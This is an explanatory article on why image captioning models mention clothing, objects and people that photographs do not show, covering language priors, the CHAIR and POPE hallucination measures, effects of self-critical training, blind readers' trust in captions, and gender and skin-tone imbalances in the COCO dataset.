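# Language Priors in Image Captioning: Why Models Describe Clothing, Objects and People That the Image Does Not Show

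## How a captioning model writes a sentence about an image

An image captioning model takes an image and returns a sentence or paragraph describing it. Since about 2015, most of these models have been neural networks trained on photographs paired with human-written descriptions. Their sentences are usually fluent, but some mention clothing, objects or people that the photograph does not show.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) includes a typical example. A standard model captioned a photograph "a man wearing a suit holding a banana". A second program, which edits captions to make them less stereotyped, changed this to "a man in a jacket holding a banana". The researchers count "suit" as an error, so one of the original caption's eight words is wrong. They add that "suit" occurs with men 82% of the time in the model's training data. The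 model may have produced the word because of that association, but the figure doesn't prove it. Following the sentence as the model produces it helps show how the training data could lead to this error.

### Encoder and decoder

A captioning model has two main parts. The image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The decoder turns those vectors into a caption, one word (or piece of a word) at a time.

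*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) describes UpDn, the model that produced "suit". Its encoder is an object detector, which picks out up to 100 rectangular regions that probably contain something and converts each into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The detector also guesses a label for each region, but the decoder receives only the vectors, so it has to turn those numbers into a word such as "jacket" itself.

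UpDn's decoder has two LSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the sentence so far from each word to the next. At every step, the first layer takes in the previous word, an average of all the region vectors and the second layer's latest output. From these it computes a weight for each region, a procedure called attention. The second layer receives the weighted average of the region vectors and outputs a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 10,010. The program picks a word, feeds it back in and repeats until it picks an end marker.

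Greedy decoding picks the most probable word each time. *From Show to Tell*, a 2021 survey by Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues, notes that errors accumulate quickly with this method, since each wrong word becomes part of the input for the next. The usual alternative, beam search, keeps several partial sentences and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. This helps when a poor early choice leads to an improbable sentence, but not when the model assigns the highest probability to a false one.

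### The probability of a caption

All of this comes down to one equation. Write $I$ for the image and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ for the words of the caption. The probability of the whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the image and the words before it:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, I)$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built *Show and Tell*, one of the first neural captioners, directly on it.

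Suppose that after "a man wearing a" the decoder gives "suit" a probability of 0.40, "jacket" 0.25 and "hat" 0.15, with the remainder spread over thousands of other words. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, "suit". The probability of every later word is then conditional on "suit", and the decoder never goes back to change it.

The probabilities come from training. For each training image there is a human caption $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

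$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t^* \mid w_1^*,\dots,w_{t-1}^*, I)$$

The loss is the sum, over every position in the caption, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the person wrote. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the position adds about 0.7 to the loss. If it gave only 0.05, the position adds about 3. During training, the earlier words come from the human caption, but when the trained model describes a new photograph, they come from its own output, including any mistakes.

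The loss falls when the network gives the correct word a higher probability, and it falls by the same amount whether the increase comes from the image or from the preceding words. It doesn't measure whether a caption is true. If "suit" often follows "a man wearing a" in the training captions, the network can lower its loss on those captions while making little use of the image.

### The photographs and captions in COCO

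Most of the human captions in this research come from one dataset, COCO (Common Objects in Context), whose collection is described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). The photographs came from Flickr searches for pairs drawn from 80 object categories and various types of scene, which were meant to find several objects together in their natural surroundings. Paid online workers then wrote five captions for each image. They were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, to leave out unimportant details and not to give people proper names.

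The official release has 82,783 images for training, 40,504 for validation (checking and tuning a model during development) and 40,775 for testing. Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private so that nobody could tune a model to them. That makes everyday experiments awkward, so most researchers use the Karpathy split, which comes from *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2014). The split keeps 5,000 of the official validation images for validation, uses another 5,000 for testing and moves the rest into training, which brings the training set to 113,287 images.

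The choice of split can determine whether a test result is valid. Hirota and colleagues wanted to test captioners on 10,780 official validation images for which other researchers had recorded the gender of the people shown. Most publicly available models had already trained on many of those images because they used the Karpathy split, so Hirota and colleagues retrained every model on only the 82,783 official training images.

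### Language prior, grounding and overfitting

The language prior is the probability a model gives to a word based on the preceding words alone. It is written $p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$, which is the earlier expression without $I$. Grounding is roughly the opposite, the degree to which a word depends on evidence in the image.

Bayes' rule shows how the two ought to combine. Call the words so far $c$, for context. Then

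$$\frac{p(\text{suit} \mid c, I)}{p(\text{jacket} \mid c, I)} = \frac{p(\text{suit} \mid c)}{p(\text{jacket} \mid c)} \times \frac{p(I \mid c, \text{suit})}{p(I \mid c, \text{jacket})}$$

The first ratio on the right is the language prior and the second is the evidence from the picture. If wording alone makes "suit" four times as probable as "jacket", the picture has to fit "jacket" more than four times as well as "suit" for "jacket" to be the more probable word. A real network does not compute the two ratios separately, and it may not give each its proper weight.

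A decoder needs a language prior to produce grammatical English, because no patch of pixels corresponds to a word like "of" in "on top of". Stefanini and colleagues describe one design that gives the decoder an extra learned vector to use in place of the image for words like "the" and "of". Relying on the prior is also sensible for visible things when the photograph is blurred or dark. It becomes a problem when the prior overrides what a clear image shows. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses "language prior" to mean this over-reliance, and gives the example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana.

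Vinyals and colleagues traced many of their training difficulties to overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that are peculiar to its training data and fail on new data. They blamed the size of the datasets, since the good ones had fewer than 100,000 images. Their decoder receives the image only once, before the first word, because supplying it again at every step made the network overfit more easily.

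For one captioning model, the best caption for an image was already in the training set, word for word, 80% of the time. Karpathy and Fei-Fei found that their own model repeated training captions 60% of the time with beam search, which looks more thoroughly for probable sentences, and only 25% of the time with greedy decoding. Repetition alone doesn't prove overfitting, since "a man throwing a frisbee in a park" is true of many photographs. New sentences can also consist largely of familiar phrases. Karpathy and Fei-Fei's model produced "man in black shirt is playing a guitar", which appears nowhere in the training captions, but "man in black shirt" appears 20 times and the part about playing a guitar 60 times. The image may well have justified combining those phrases, but the same process can also produce a caption for a scene the image doesn't show.

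### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. In captioning the source is the image, so a hallucination is a mention of an object, attribute or person that the image does not show. Some researchers, as in *HALP* (2026), also include false relations between things that are present. People rarely make such mistakes. When Chen and colleagues modelled how COCO's annotators choose their words, they assumed that nobody names an object unless it is in the picture, and the model still fitted the data fairly well.

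The definition concerns the caption and doesn't specify a cause. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main likely causes. One is visual misclassification, in which the encoder's vectors for a jacket resemble those for a suit and the decoder chooses the wrong word. The other is over-reliance on the language prior, in which the decoder produces "suit" because that word often follows "a man wearing a". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) calls failed perception "visual illusion" and a prior that overrides the image "language hallucination".

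A single wrong word can have either cause, and the caption alone isn't enough to tell which. To investigate, Rohrbach and colleagues used two more models, one that predicts objects from the image alone and one that predicts words from the earlier words alone. A captioner had written "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, but the text-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", which points fairly clearly to the language prior.

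Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, separate the effects of poor vision from those of language priors by asking a model questions about an image. For a baseball scene, they ask whether the picture contains a baseball bat, which is present; a statue, which is absent and unlikely; and a baseball cap, which is absent but very plausible. A model with poor vision should do badly on the bat and the statue too. A model that gets those right and still reports a cap is probably relying on what usually goes with baseball.

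There is no test of this kind for the published suit caption. Hirota and colleagues attribute the error to the association between suits and men, and the 82% figure makes that plausible. But a jacket looks much like the top half of a suit, so the model may have misclassified it. Both causes may have contributed, since the prior has the least visual evidence to overcome when two things look alike.

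Omission is a separate failure from hallucination. The caption "A man holding a banana" leaves out the jacket but is true. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that captions are summaries and aren't expected to list everything in the scene, and COCO instructed its annotators to skip minor details. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which compares captions claim by claim, counts missing facts separately from claims that the image contradicts. Combining the two counts would hide a trade-off, because a model can avoid nearly all hallucination by saying very little.

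### From LSTM captioners to vision-language models

The earliest neural captioners, such as *Show and Tell*, joined a convolutional network (a standard image-recognition network) to an LSTM decoder. The decoder received the image as a single vector, which left little room for detail. In 2015 *Show, Attend and Tell* added attention over a grid of image areas, so the decoder could draw on different parts of the picture for different words. UpDn later replaced the grid with detected objects. The term "encoder-LSTM model" covers all of these designs.

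Captioning models next adopted the transformer, a type of network that does not keep a running summary. A transformer decoder connects each new word directly to all the earlier words and, through a separate step called cross-attention, to the image vectors. Transformers also made it practical to train on far more data before training on COCO. OSCAR, a captioner that appears in many later bias studies, was first trained on 6.5 million image-text pairs. CLIP, whose image encoder other captioners use, was trained on 400 million.

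Today's systems are vision-language models. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model draw on the encoder's output. The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches and produces a vector for each. The language model is a large general-purpose one, and after further training on instructions the combined system can answer questions about an image as well as describe it. The user's request therefore joins the equation. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes it with the request as $q$ and the output as tokens (words or word pieces) $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

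$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid I, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, I, q)$$

Apart from $q$, this equation is the same as the one from 2014, but the source of the language prior has changed much more. UpDn learned its wording only from COCO's captions, whereas the language model in a current system is first trained on a huge amount of text without images. Long and colleagues point out that this text-only stage uses far more data and computing power than the later training with images, and they think this imbalance is why such models tend to fall back on memorised wording.

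## How false details are counted, and what they cost readers

Anyone can see from the photograph that the man with the banana is wearing a jacket, not a suit. Comparing captioning models takes thousands of such checks, so researchers usually automate them. The best-known measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### How CHAIR works

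CHAIR compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects in the photograph. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are false, and the other gives the share of captions with at least one false object:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

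A model called Neural Baby Talk (NBT) wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench) and one of them is false, so its CHAIR_i is 1/3. Its CHAIR_s is 1 because it contains at least one false object, and a caption with none would score 0. Over a whole test set, CHAIR_s is the percentage of captions that contain at least one false object.

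The program recognises only the 80 object categories that COCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. It splits each caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks the words up in a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person" and "puppy" to "dog". Without the list, the program would count a correct "dog" as an error where the human captions had "puppy". A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

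To decide what the photograph contains, the program combines the annotators' object labels with the objects named in the human captions, because each source is incomplete. The labels include "dining table", for example, but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "table". Captions often omit objects that are in the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high.

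### The 2018 comparison

On the Karpathy test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a false object. The table gives the results for six models, and the last two columns show results after a second stage of training, described below. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches the human-written ones, and higher scores are better.

| Model | What the decoder receives | CIDEr | Captions with a false object | CIDEr after second stage | Captions with a false object after second stage |
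|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | one image vector, at every word | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | one image vector, at the start | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | attention over a grid | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | attention over a grid, two LSTM layers | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB (UpDn) | attention over detected regions | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
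| NBT | detected objects | 105.1 | 7.4% | not tested | not tested |

Models with attention did better, but attention explains only part of the gap. When Rohrbach and colleagues replaced TopDown's attention with an average over the grid, the rate in that experiment rose from 10.8% to 14.2%. Removing the grid as well raised it to 25.7%. So most of the benefit seems to come from having information about separate parts of the image. NBT's low rate may be partly due to its object detector, which learned from COCO's object labels, the same categories that CHAIR counts.

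The rates also depend on how familiar the test photographs are. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on a version of COCO whose test captions contain pairs of objects that never appear together in training. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested newer captioners with far more pretraining and still found a false object in roughly one caption in ten.

### Why caption scores miss the error

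Before CHAIR, researchers mostly judged captions by their similarity to human ones. CIDEr measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with the human captions, giving more weight to runs that are rare in the dataset. Two other common scores are METEOR, which matches individual words, and SPICE, which matches objects, attributes and relations. A false object lowers all of these scores somewhat, but enough correct words can make up for it.

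That appears to have happened with the bench. NBT's caption, which mentioned it, got a CIDEr score of 0.87 (87 on the scale in the table). TopDown's caption was only "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is true, and it got 0.54. NBT's caption also scored higher on SPICE, by 0.22 to 0.13. The true caption scored slightly higher only on METEOR.

Rohrbach and colleagues then made a version of TopDown that could name any of the 80 objects only if it was in the photograph. For one image with no cat in it, ordinary TopDown produced "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", while the restricted version produced "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". The caption that mentioned a cat had a higher CIDEr score (69.7 against 52.5), but the other had higher SPICE and METEOR scores. Across all of TopDown's captions, the correlation between a caption's score and the absence of false objects was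 only about 0.17 to 0.22, depending on the metric.

A caption can avoid false objects and still be useless, so CHAIR is not a full substitute for other caption measures. In a test with 500 images, human raters scored captions from five models on a scale of 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with their ratings, and adding CHAIR raised it to 0.32. Even together, the two measures left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

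### Training for the score

The cross-entropy loss works on one word at a time, whereas researchers compare finished captions. Self-critical training, a second stage that became common after 2017, closes this gap by optimising CIDEr directly. The model generates one caption $\hat{w}$ by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, and another, $w^g$, by greedy decoding. The training program calculates the CIDEr score $r$ of each and adjusts the network to lower this loss:

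$$L_{SC} = -\bigl(r(\hat{w}) - r(w^g)\bigr)\sum_t \log p(\hat{w}_t \mid \hat{w}_1,\dots,\hat{w}_{t-1}, I)$$

Training makes the words of the random caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one and less probable if it scores lower. The method is "self-critical" because it compares the random caption's score with that of the model's own greedy caption.

The loss has no separate term for false objects, so it penalizes them as lightly as CIDEr does. TopDown's CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of its captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The rates for Att2In and UpDn also rose, but LRCN's did not change and FC's fell by a percentage point, so this training often increases hallucination, but not always.

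Dai and colleagues found the same split among later models. Self-critical training raised the rate for VinVL Base from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO, and from 21.2% to 32.1% on photographs of objects outside COCO's categories. For a stronger model, OFA Large, the rate fell from 8.9% to 8.1% on COCO but rose from 10.2% to 12.4% on the unfamiliar photographs. One of the unfamiliar photographs showed a green rubbish bin with a face on it. VinVL Base described the face correctly before the extra training, but afterwards called it a picture of a dog. Dai and colleagues suspect that the training encourages models to add specific details even when they have little basis for them.

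### What CHAIR leaves out

For "a man wearing a suit holding a banana", CHAIR counts two objects, a person and a banana. Both are in the photograph, so the caption gets a perfect score of 0. CHAIR's list of 80 objects has no suit or jacket, and its closest item to clothing is "tie". The list also leaves out colours, numbers, positions and actions. The synonym list maps both "man" and "woman" to "person", so CHAIR cannot detect gender errors. Stereotyped wording needs a separate measure, such as LIC, which tests how much better a classifier can predict gender or skin tone from model captions than from human ones.

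To extend the list to their second dataset, Dai and colleagues had to reduce its 600 object classes to 139 broader categories before they could use CHAIR on it. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that studies' rates are hard to compare because some studies draw these categories more finely than others.

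Caption length became another difficulty once vision-language models began writing whole paragraphs. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A caption with three objects then has a 14% chance of containing at least one false object ($1 - 0.95^3$), and a description with ten has a 40% chance. The model's CHAIR_s is almost three times as high for the longer descriptions, even though its error rate per object is the same.

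The error rates of real models also change with the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. For LLaVA, an early open model, the share of outputs with a false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The average output grew from 64 to 91 words, but length cannot fully explain the increase, because the share of mentioned objects that were false also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. A CHAIR figure for a vision-language model therefore means little unless both the prompt and the length of the answers are reported.

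### Asking yes/no questions

Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which does without captions. The model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" with yes or no. They used 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that were present and three about objects that were absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

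- at random;
- from the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset ("popular");
- from the objects that most often occur together with those in the image ("adversarial").

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of questions correctly when the absent objects were chosen at random, 81.4% when they were popular objects and 74.4% when they were adversarial ones. The models were least accurate when the absent objects would have suited the scene. In every version of the test, LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of questions and got barely half of all questions right.

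POPE's main score, F1, hides this kind of failure. It combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of objects in the image that the model confirms are there. A model that answers yes to every question gets 50% on the first and 100% on the second, for an F1 of 66.7. Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 when they reworded the question. But a model that nearly always answers yes would get about that score with any wording, so LLaVA was a poor test of POPE's stability.

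The check on whether the answers match the captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, five of which appeared in its captions.

A yes/no question also helps the model by naming the object to look for. Lovenia and colleagues instead asked open questions whose right answer was "none", "nobody" or similar. One model reported a man on a bench where nobody was sitting. All ten models they tested, including InstructBLIP, got fewer than 10% of these questions right.

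By 2025, the original POPE had become too easy. According to *DASH* (2025), current models wrongly answer yes to only a few of its questions, and in many of those cases the mistake is in COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels, which noticeably changes the ranking of models. Good scores on POPE are therefore no longer strong evidence of reliable descriptions. POPE's questions also cover only whether an object is present. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes such as colour.

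### Marking the false words

Another approach is to mark the exact words in a description that are false. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built detectors to do this. Detectors are programs that estimate, for each character in a model's answer about an image, the probability that it belongs to a false statement. They also had to sort the errors into five types: inventions, mischaracterisations of something visible, misread text, wrong counts and everything else. The false bench would be an invention, and calling a jacket a suit would be a mischaracterisation, so this method can cover clothing, which CHAIR cannot.

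The data consist of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Most came from five open vision-language models. People wrote 1,600 of the answers, with deliberate errors, so that the test would stay useful after those models became obsolete. Many questions were designed to provoke mistakes, so the data can't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

One score measures overlap by dividing the number of characters that both the annotators and the detector marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "suit" and the detector marks "a suit", the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The best systems averaged 0.51 across the four languages. A second score is the correlation between the detector's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The best systems reached 0.58 on this score, but only 0.46 when they also had to identify the type of error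 correctly.

English was the hardest language, with a best correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for Chinese. Detectors also tended to miss errors altogether, marking nothing in 31% to 46% of answers, depending on the language, although only 16% to 26% of answers had no annotated errors. For now, automatic marking can help a person check descriptions but is too unreliable to replace human checking. The order of the leading teams is also uncertain, since the winning English system could plausibly rank anywhere from first to tenth on a different sample of test items.

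### How sighted people rate different errors

All of these measures count every false object or marked character equally, but people judge some errors to be worse than others. In *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020) wrote four false Chinese descriptions for each of seven COCO photographs of people. Each differed from the correct description by a single character, which changed the person's gender or age, or the type or colour of their clothing. For example, "a man in a yellow shirt" became a man in a yellow coat. Sixty-one sighted Chinese speakers rated the quality of the false descriptions from 0 to 100, seeing each one next to the photograph and the correct description.

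Colour errors got the lowest average rating, 36.5, followed by gender at 41.0, type of clothing at 45.9 and age at 50.6. The researchers had expected the wrong garment to bother people more than the wrong colour, but found the opposite. They suggest that a wrong colour is obvious at a glance, while a wrong gender matters for social reasons. But the differences between gender and either kind of clothing error were too small to be statistically reliable. Nobody rated a correct description, so the ratings rank the errors but don't measure how much each one lowers a caption's quality.

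A thesis by Heracleous (2022), *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, again found different ratings for different errors, among English speakers. The order of severity is less settled. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, repeated the Chinese experiment with 25 students in a laboratory and did not show them the correct description beside the photograph. Gender errors were now rated worst, at about 25 points, followed by colour errors at about 33 and errors of age and type of clothing at about 53 each.

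In both Chinese experiments, the wrong garment was among the milder errors. When the students had a correct written description to compare with instead of the photograph, their ratings for colour and clothing errors rose by about six points, while their rating for gender errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rate the same descriptions. The models rated gender errors harshly, as people did, but rated colour errors too leniently. Researchers who use such models to grade captions could therefore underestimate how much a wrong colour bothers people.

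### What happens when the reader cannot see the image

Blind readers are among those who depend most on captions, and they usually can't compare a caption with the photograph or with a correct description. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, interviewed six blind Twitter users as they went through 14 tweets with machine-written captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that captions could be wrong, and many captions included a statement of the system's confidence.

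The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. One explained, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference". When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they tended to invent a connection. Hillary Clinton had tweeted that some people "may say our best days are behind us", with a photograph of herself walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder might be an older man, and said she would probably have shared the tweet. She had earlier rated her trust in captions at only 50% and said she normally checked images with her daughter before sharing them.

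MacLeod and colleagues followed this with an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired people went through ten tweets. Some got captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others got captions that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Average trust in the captions was 3.9 out of 5, and the wording made no significant difference to it. For captions that clashed with their tweets, stressing the chance of error lowered trust only from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Such warnings also depend on how well the system estimates its own accuracy. One caption gave a 98% chance that a photograph showed a horse in a green field, when it showed an alligator on a golf course.

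These captions came from a 2016 system whose mistakes were often absurd, so the exact levels of trust may not apply to today's models. Blind people also have ways of checking what they are told, which *Misfitting With AI* (2024) examines. But people check when they suspect a mistake, and they have little reason to suspect a plausible one. In the online experiment, a supermarket's tweet about summer food included a photograph of pasta in pesto, which the caption described as "a plate of food with broccoli". For captions like this one, which fitted their tweets, stressing the chance of error did not reduce trust, and it slightly raised the average helpfulness rating, from 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Errors from a language prior are likely to be similarly plausible, because they fit the rest of the caption.

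## What models learn from a limited set of human captions

COCO's official training set has 413,915 captions, which is a small amount of text for learning both English phrasing and what people, clothes and everyday objects look like. Some phrases appear hundreds of times, and many ordinary scenes are missing. A model trained on these captions learns which words tend to go together in COCO, and it also picks up the habits and guesses of the people who wrote them.

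### Stock phrases

Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022) found in *What's in a Caption?* that COCO's captions contain 35,341 different words, but just 824 of them make up 90% of the text. They estimated that the preceding words leave a real choice about the next word only about 3.5 times in a ten-word caption. The figure is 3.7 for WikiText-103, a standard collection of general text, so captions aren't unusual in that respect. But they also estimated that when only the previous word is known, more than one word can follow in about 54% of cases in COCO, compared with 95% in WikiText-103.

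Suits are a good example of a fixed pairing. In a thesis called *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) counted 2,658 uses of "a man in a" in the training captions, of which 433 continue with "suit". That gives a simple estimate of the language prior:

$$p(\text{suit} \mid \text{a man in a}) \approx \frac{433}{2658} \approx 0.16$$

A probability of 16% is high for one word out of a vocabulary of thousands. The 82% that Hirota and colleagues reported is a different quantity, namely how often a suit in the data appears with a man.

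Captioning models can even learn a fixed word order from human captions. Bhargava found 6,282 captions that mention both a man and a woman (or a boy and a girl, and so on). About half of them, 3,153, join the two in a phrase like "a man and a woman", and only 385 put the woman first. When a captioner trained on COCO described the validation images, 89 of the 95 captions that mentioned both used the man-first phrase.

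Models also repeat whole captions. In *Language Models for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) found that all their models reused training captions and gave the same caption to different test images. A recurrent network did this more than a model that tracks which details it has already mentioned. Devlin and colleagues suspected a problem with how researchers train and evaluate captioners, but also a lack of variety in COCO.

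The lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because people describing the same images repeat themselves much less than models do. According to *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* (2017), only 7% of human captions for COCO's test images also appear in the training set. Across the datasets in that study, people used 29% to 47% of the training vocabulary to describe the test images, while no model used more than 14%.

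Vinyals and colleagues found more direct evidence of overfitting when they varied how many partial sentences beam search keeps. Keeping more should help if the model's probabilities are sound, but cutting the number from 20 to 3 improved the CIDEr score more than any other change they made. It also reduced the share of generated captions that repeated a training caption from 80% to 60%. They concluded that either the model had overfitted or its training objective did not match human judgement.

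### Which objects appear with men and women

COCO's object labels include "person" but not "man" or "woman", so researchers often take gender from the captions. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) labelled an image "man" if at least one of its five captions used that word and none used "woman", and did the reverse for "woman". They dropped images whose captions mentioned both. Using these labels, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) report in *Women also Snowboard* that COCO has roughly three images of men for every image of women.

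Zhao and colleagues also introduced the usual measure of how strongly an object goes with one gender. The bias ratio towards men is

$$b(\text{object}) = \frac{\text{images with the object and men}}{\text{images with the object and men} + \text{images with the object and women}}$$

An object that appears in 90 images of men and 10 images of women has a ratio of 90/100, or 0.9. Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, found that 90% of surfboard images show only men. Across COCO's 80 object categories, the average ratio was 0.65, and 90% of the categories appeared more often with men. The 2017 study had similar results for 66 objects. Tennis rackets, snowboards and boats appeared more often with men, while knives, forks and spoons appeared more often with women.

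Both studies treat 0.5 as neutral, which can be misleading. If there are three images of men for each image of a woman, an object with no connection to gender would have a ratio of 0.75. By that standard, an object at the average of 0.65 appears in a larger share of the images of women than of the images of men, and its ratio is above 0.5 only because the dataset has fewer images of women. Surfboards, at 0.9, are associated with men by either standard. The raw ratio still matters for captioning, because if a photograph shows an object with a ratio of 0.65 and a person who is hard to make out, "man" is the better guess.

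### Why counts of the imbalance differ

Published figures for the gender imbalance range from under two to about three men for each woman, mostly because researchers count different things. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) paid workers to record the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in the validation images, rather than relying on captions.

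| Study | What it counts | How it assigns gender | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | images | "man" in at least one caption and "woman" in none, or the reverse | about 3 |
| Tang and colleagues | images of one person | the same rule with a longer list of words | about 3 |
| Bhargava | images of one person | all five captions use a word for the same gender | 1.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2021) | people large enough to judge | three workers look at each person | 2.0 |

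The workers could answer "unsure", which was the result for 26.6% of the people, but a rule based on captions has no such option. When Zhao and colleagues checked 5,413 images that already had caption-based labels, they agreed with 66.3% of the labels and contradicted only 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% of the images could not reliably be given a single label, for example because the person was too small or the image showed both men and women. Caption-based labels also correctly covered only 3,591 of the 10,780 images that the workers managed to label.

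Counting only images of one person removes some of these problems. Tang and colleagues had three people check 400 of their labels, and 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men were correct.

Small changes to the counting rule can also shift the result. If Bhargava's count includes images with four gendered captions and one neutral one, the ratio of men to women rises from 1.7 to 1.9, because annotators are more likely to call a man a "person" than to call a woman one. There is no single correct figure, but men clearly outnumber women in all of these counts.

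The imbalance in skin colour is much larger. In the 2021 labels, people with lighter skin outnumber people with darker skin by 7.5 to 1, and only 226 of 15,762 images are of women with darker skin. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. *Uncurated Image Text Datasets Shedding Light on Demographic Bias* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) labels part of a large web-based dataset and warns that the problem may be getting worse as researchers gather data from the internet with little control.

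### What annotators add

COCO's instructions told annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the photograph, or what a person might say. The instructions didn't cover people whose gender isn't visible. Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators often name a gender anyway, for example by calling a snowboarder a man when clothing hides any evidence of gender.

Caption writers sometimes guess differently about a person's gender. In one of Bhargava's examples, two captions describe a small, distant snowboarder as a woman, two as a man and one only as "a snowboarder". Only about 600 training images of a single person have captions that conflict about gender in this way. But where at least four captions agree, the one that differs describes an apparent woman as a man about three times as often as the reverse.

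Annotators' guesses are harder to detect when they agree. Three of the five captions for a blurry motorcyclist say "man" and the other two say "person", although the picture doesn't show the person's gender. For someone bundled up in bed, three captions say "woman" or "girl". Bhargava had the impression that annotators assume a man more often than a woman, but couldn't measure this because that would require finding every image in which the person's gender is unclear. These guesses also affect the caption-based counts above, which include the motorcyclist as a man with a motorcycle.

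Annotators guess about much more than gender. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a dataset of over 30,000 photographs with five captions each. One photograph shows a woman and a man with crossed arms looking at each other. One caption reads "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and three others also contain details that nobody could get from the picture. Across the dataset, annotators guessed what people were doing and why, what event they were attending, and their ethnicity, occupation and relationships. For instance, they often described an adult near children as their parent.

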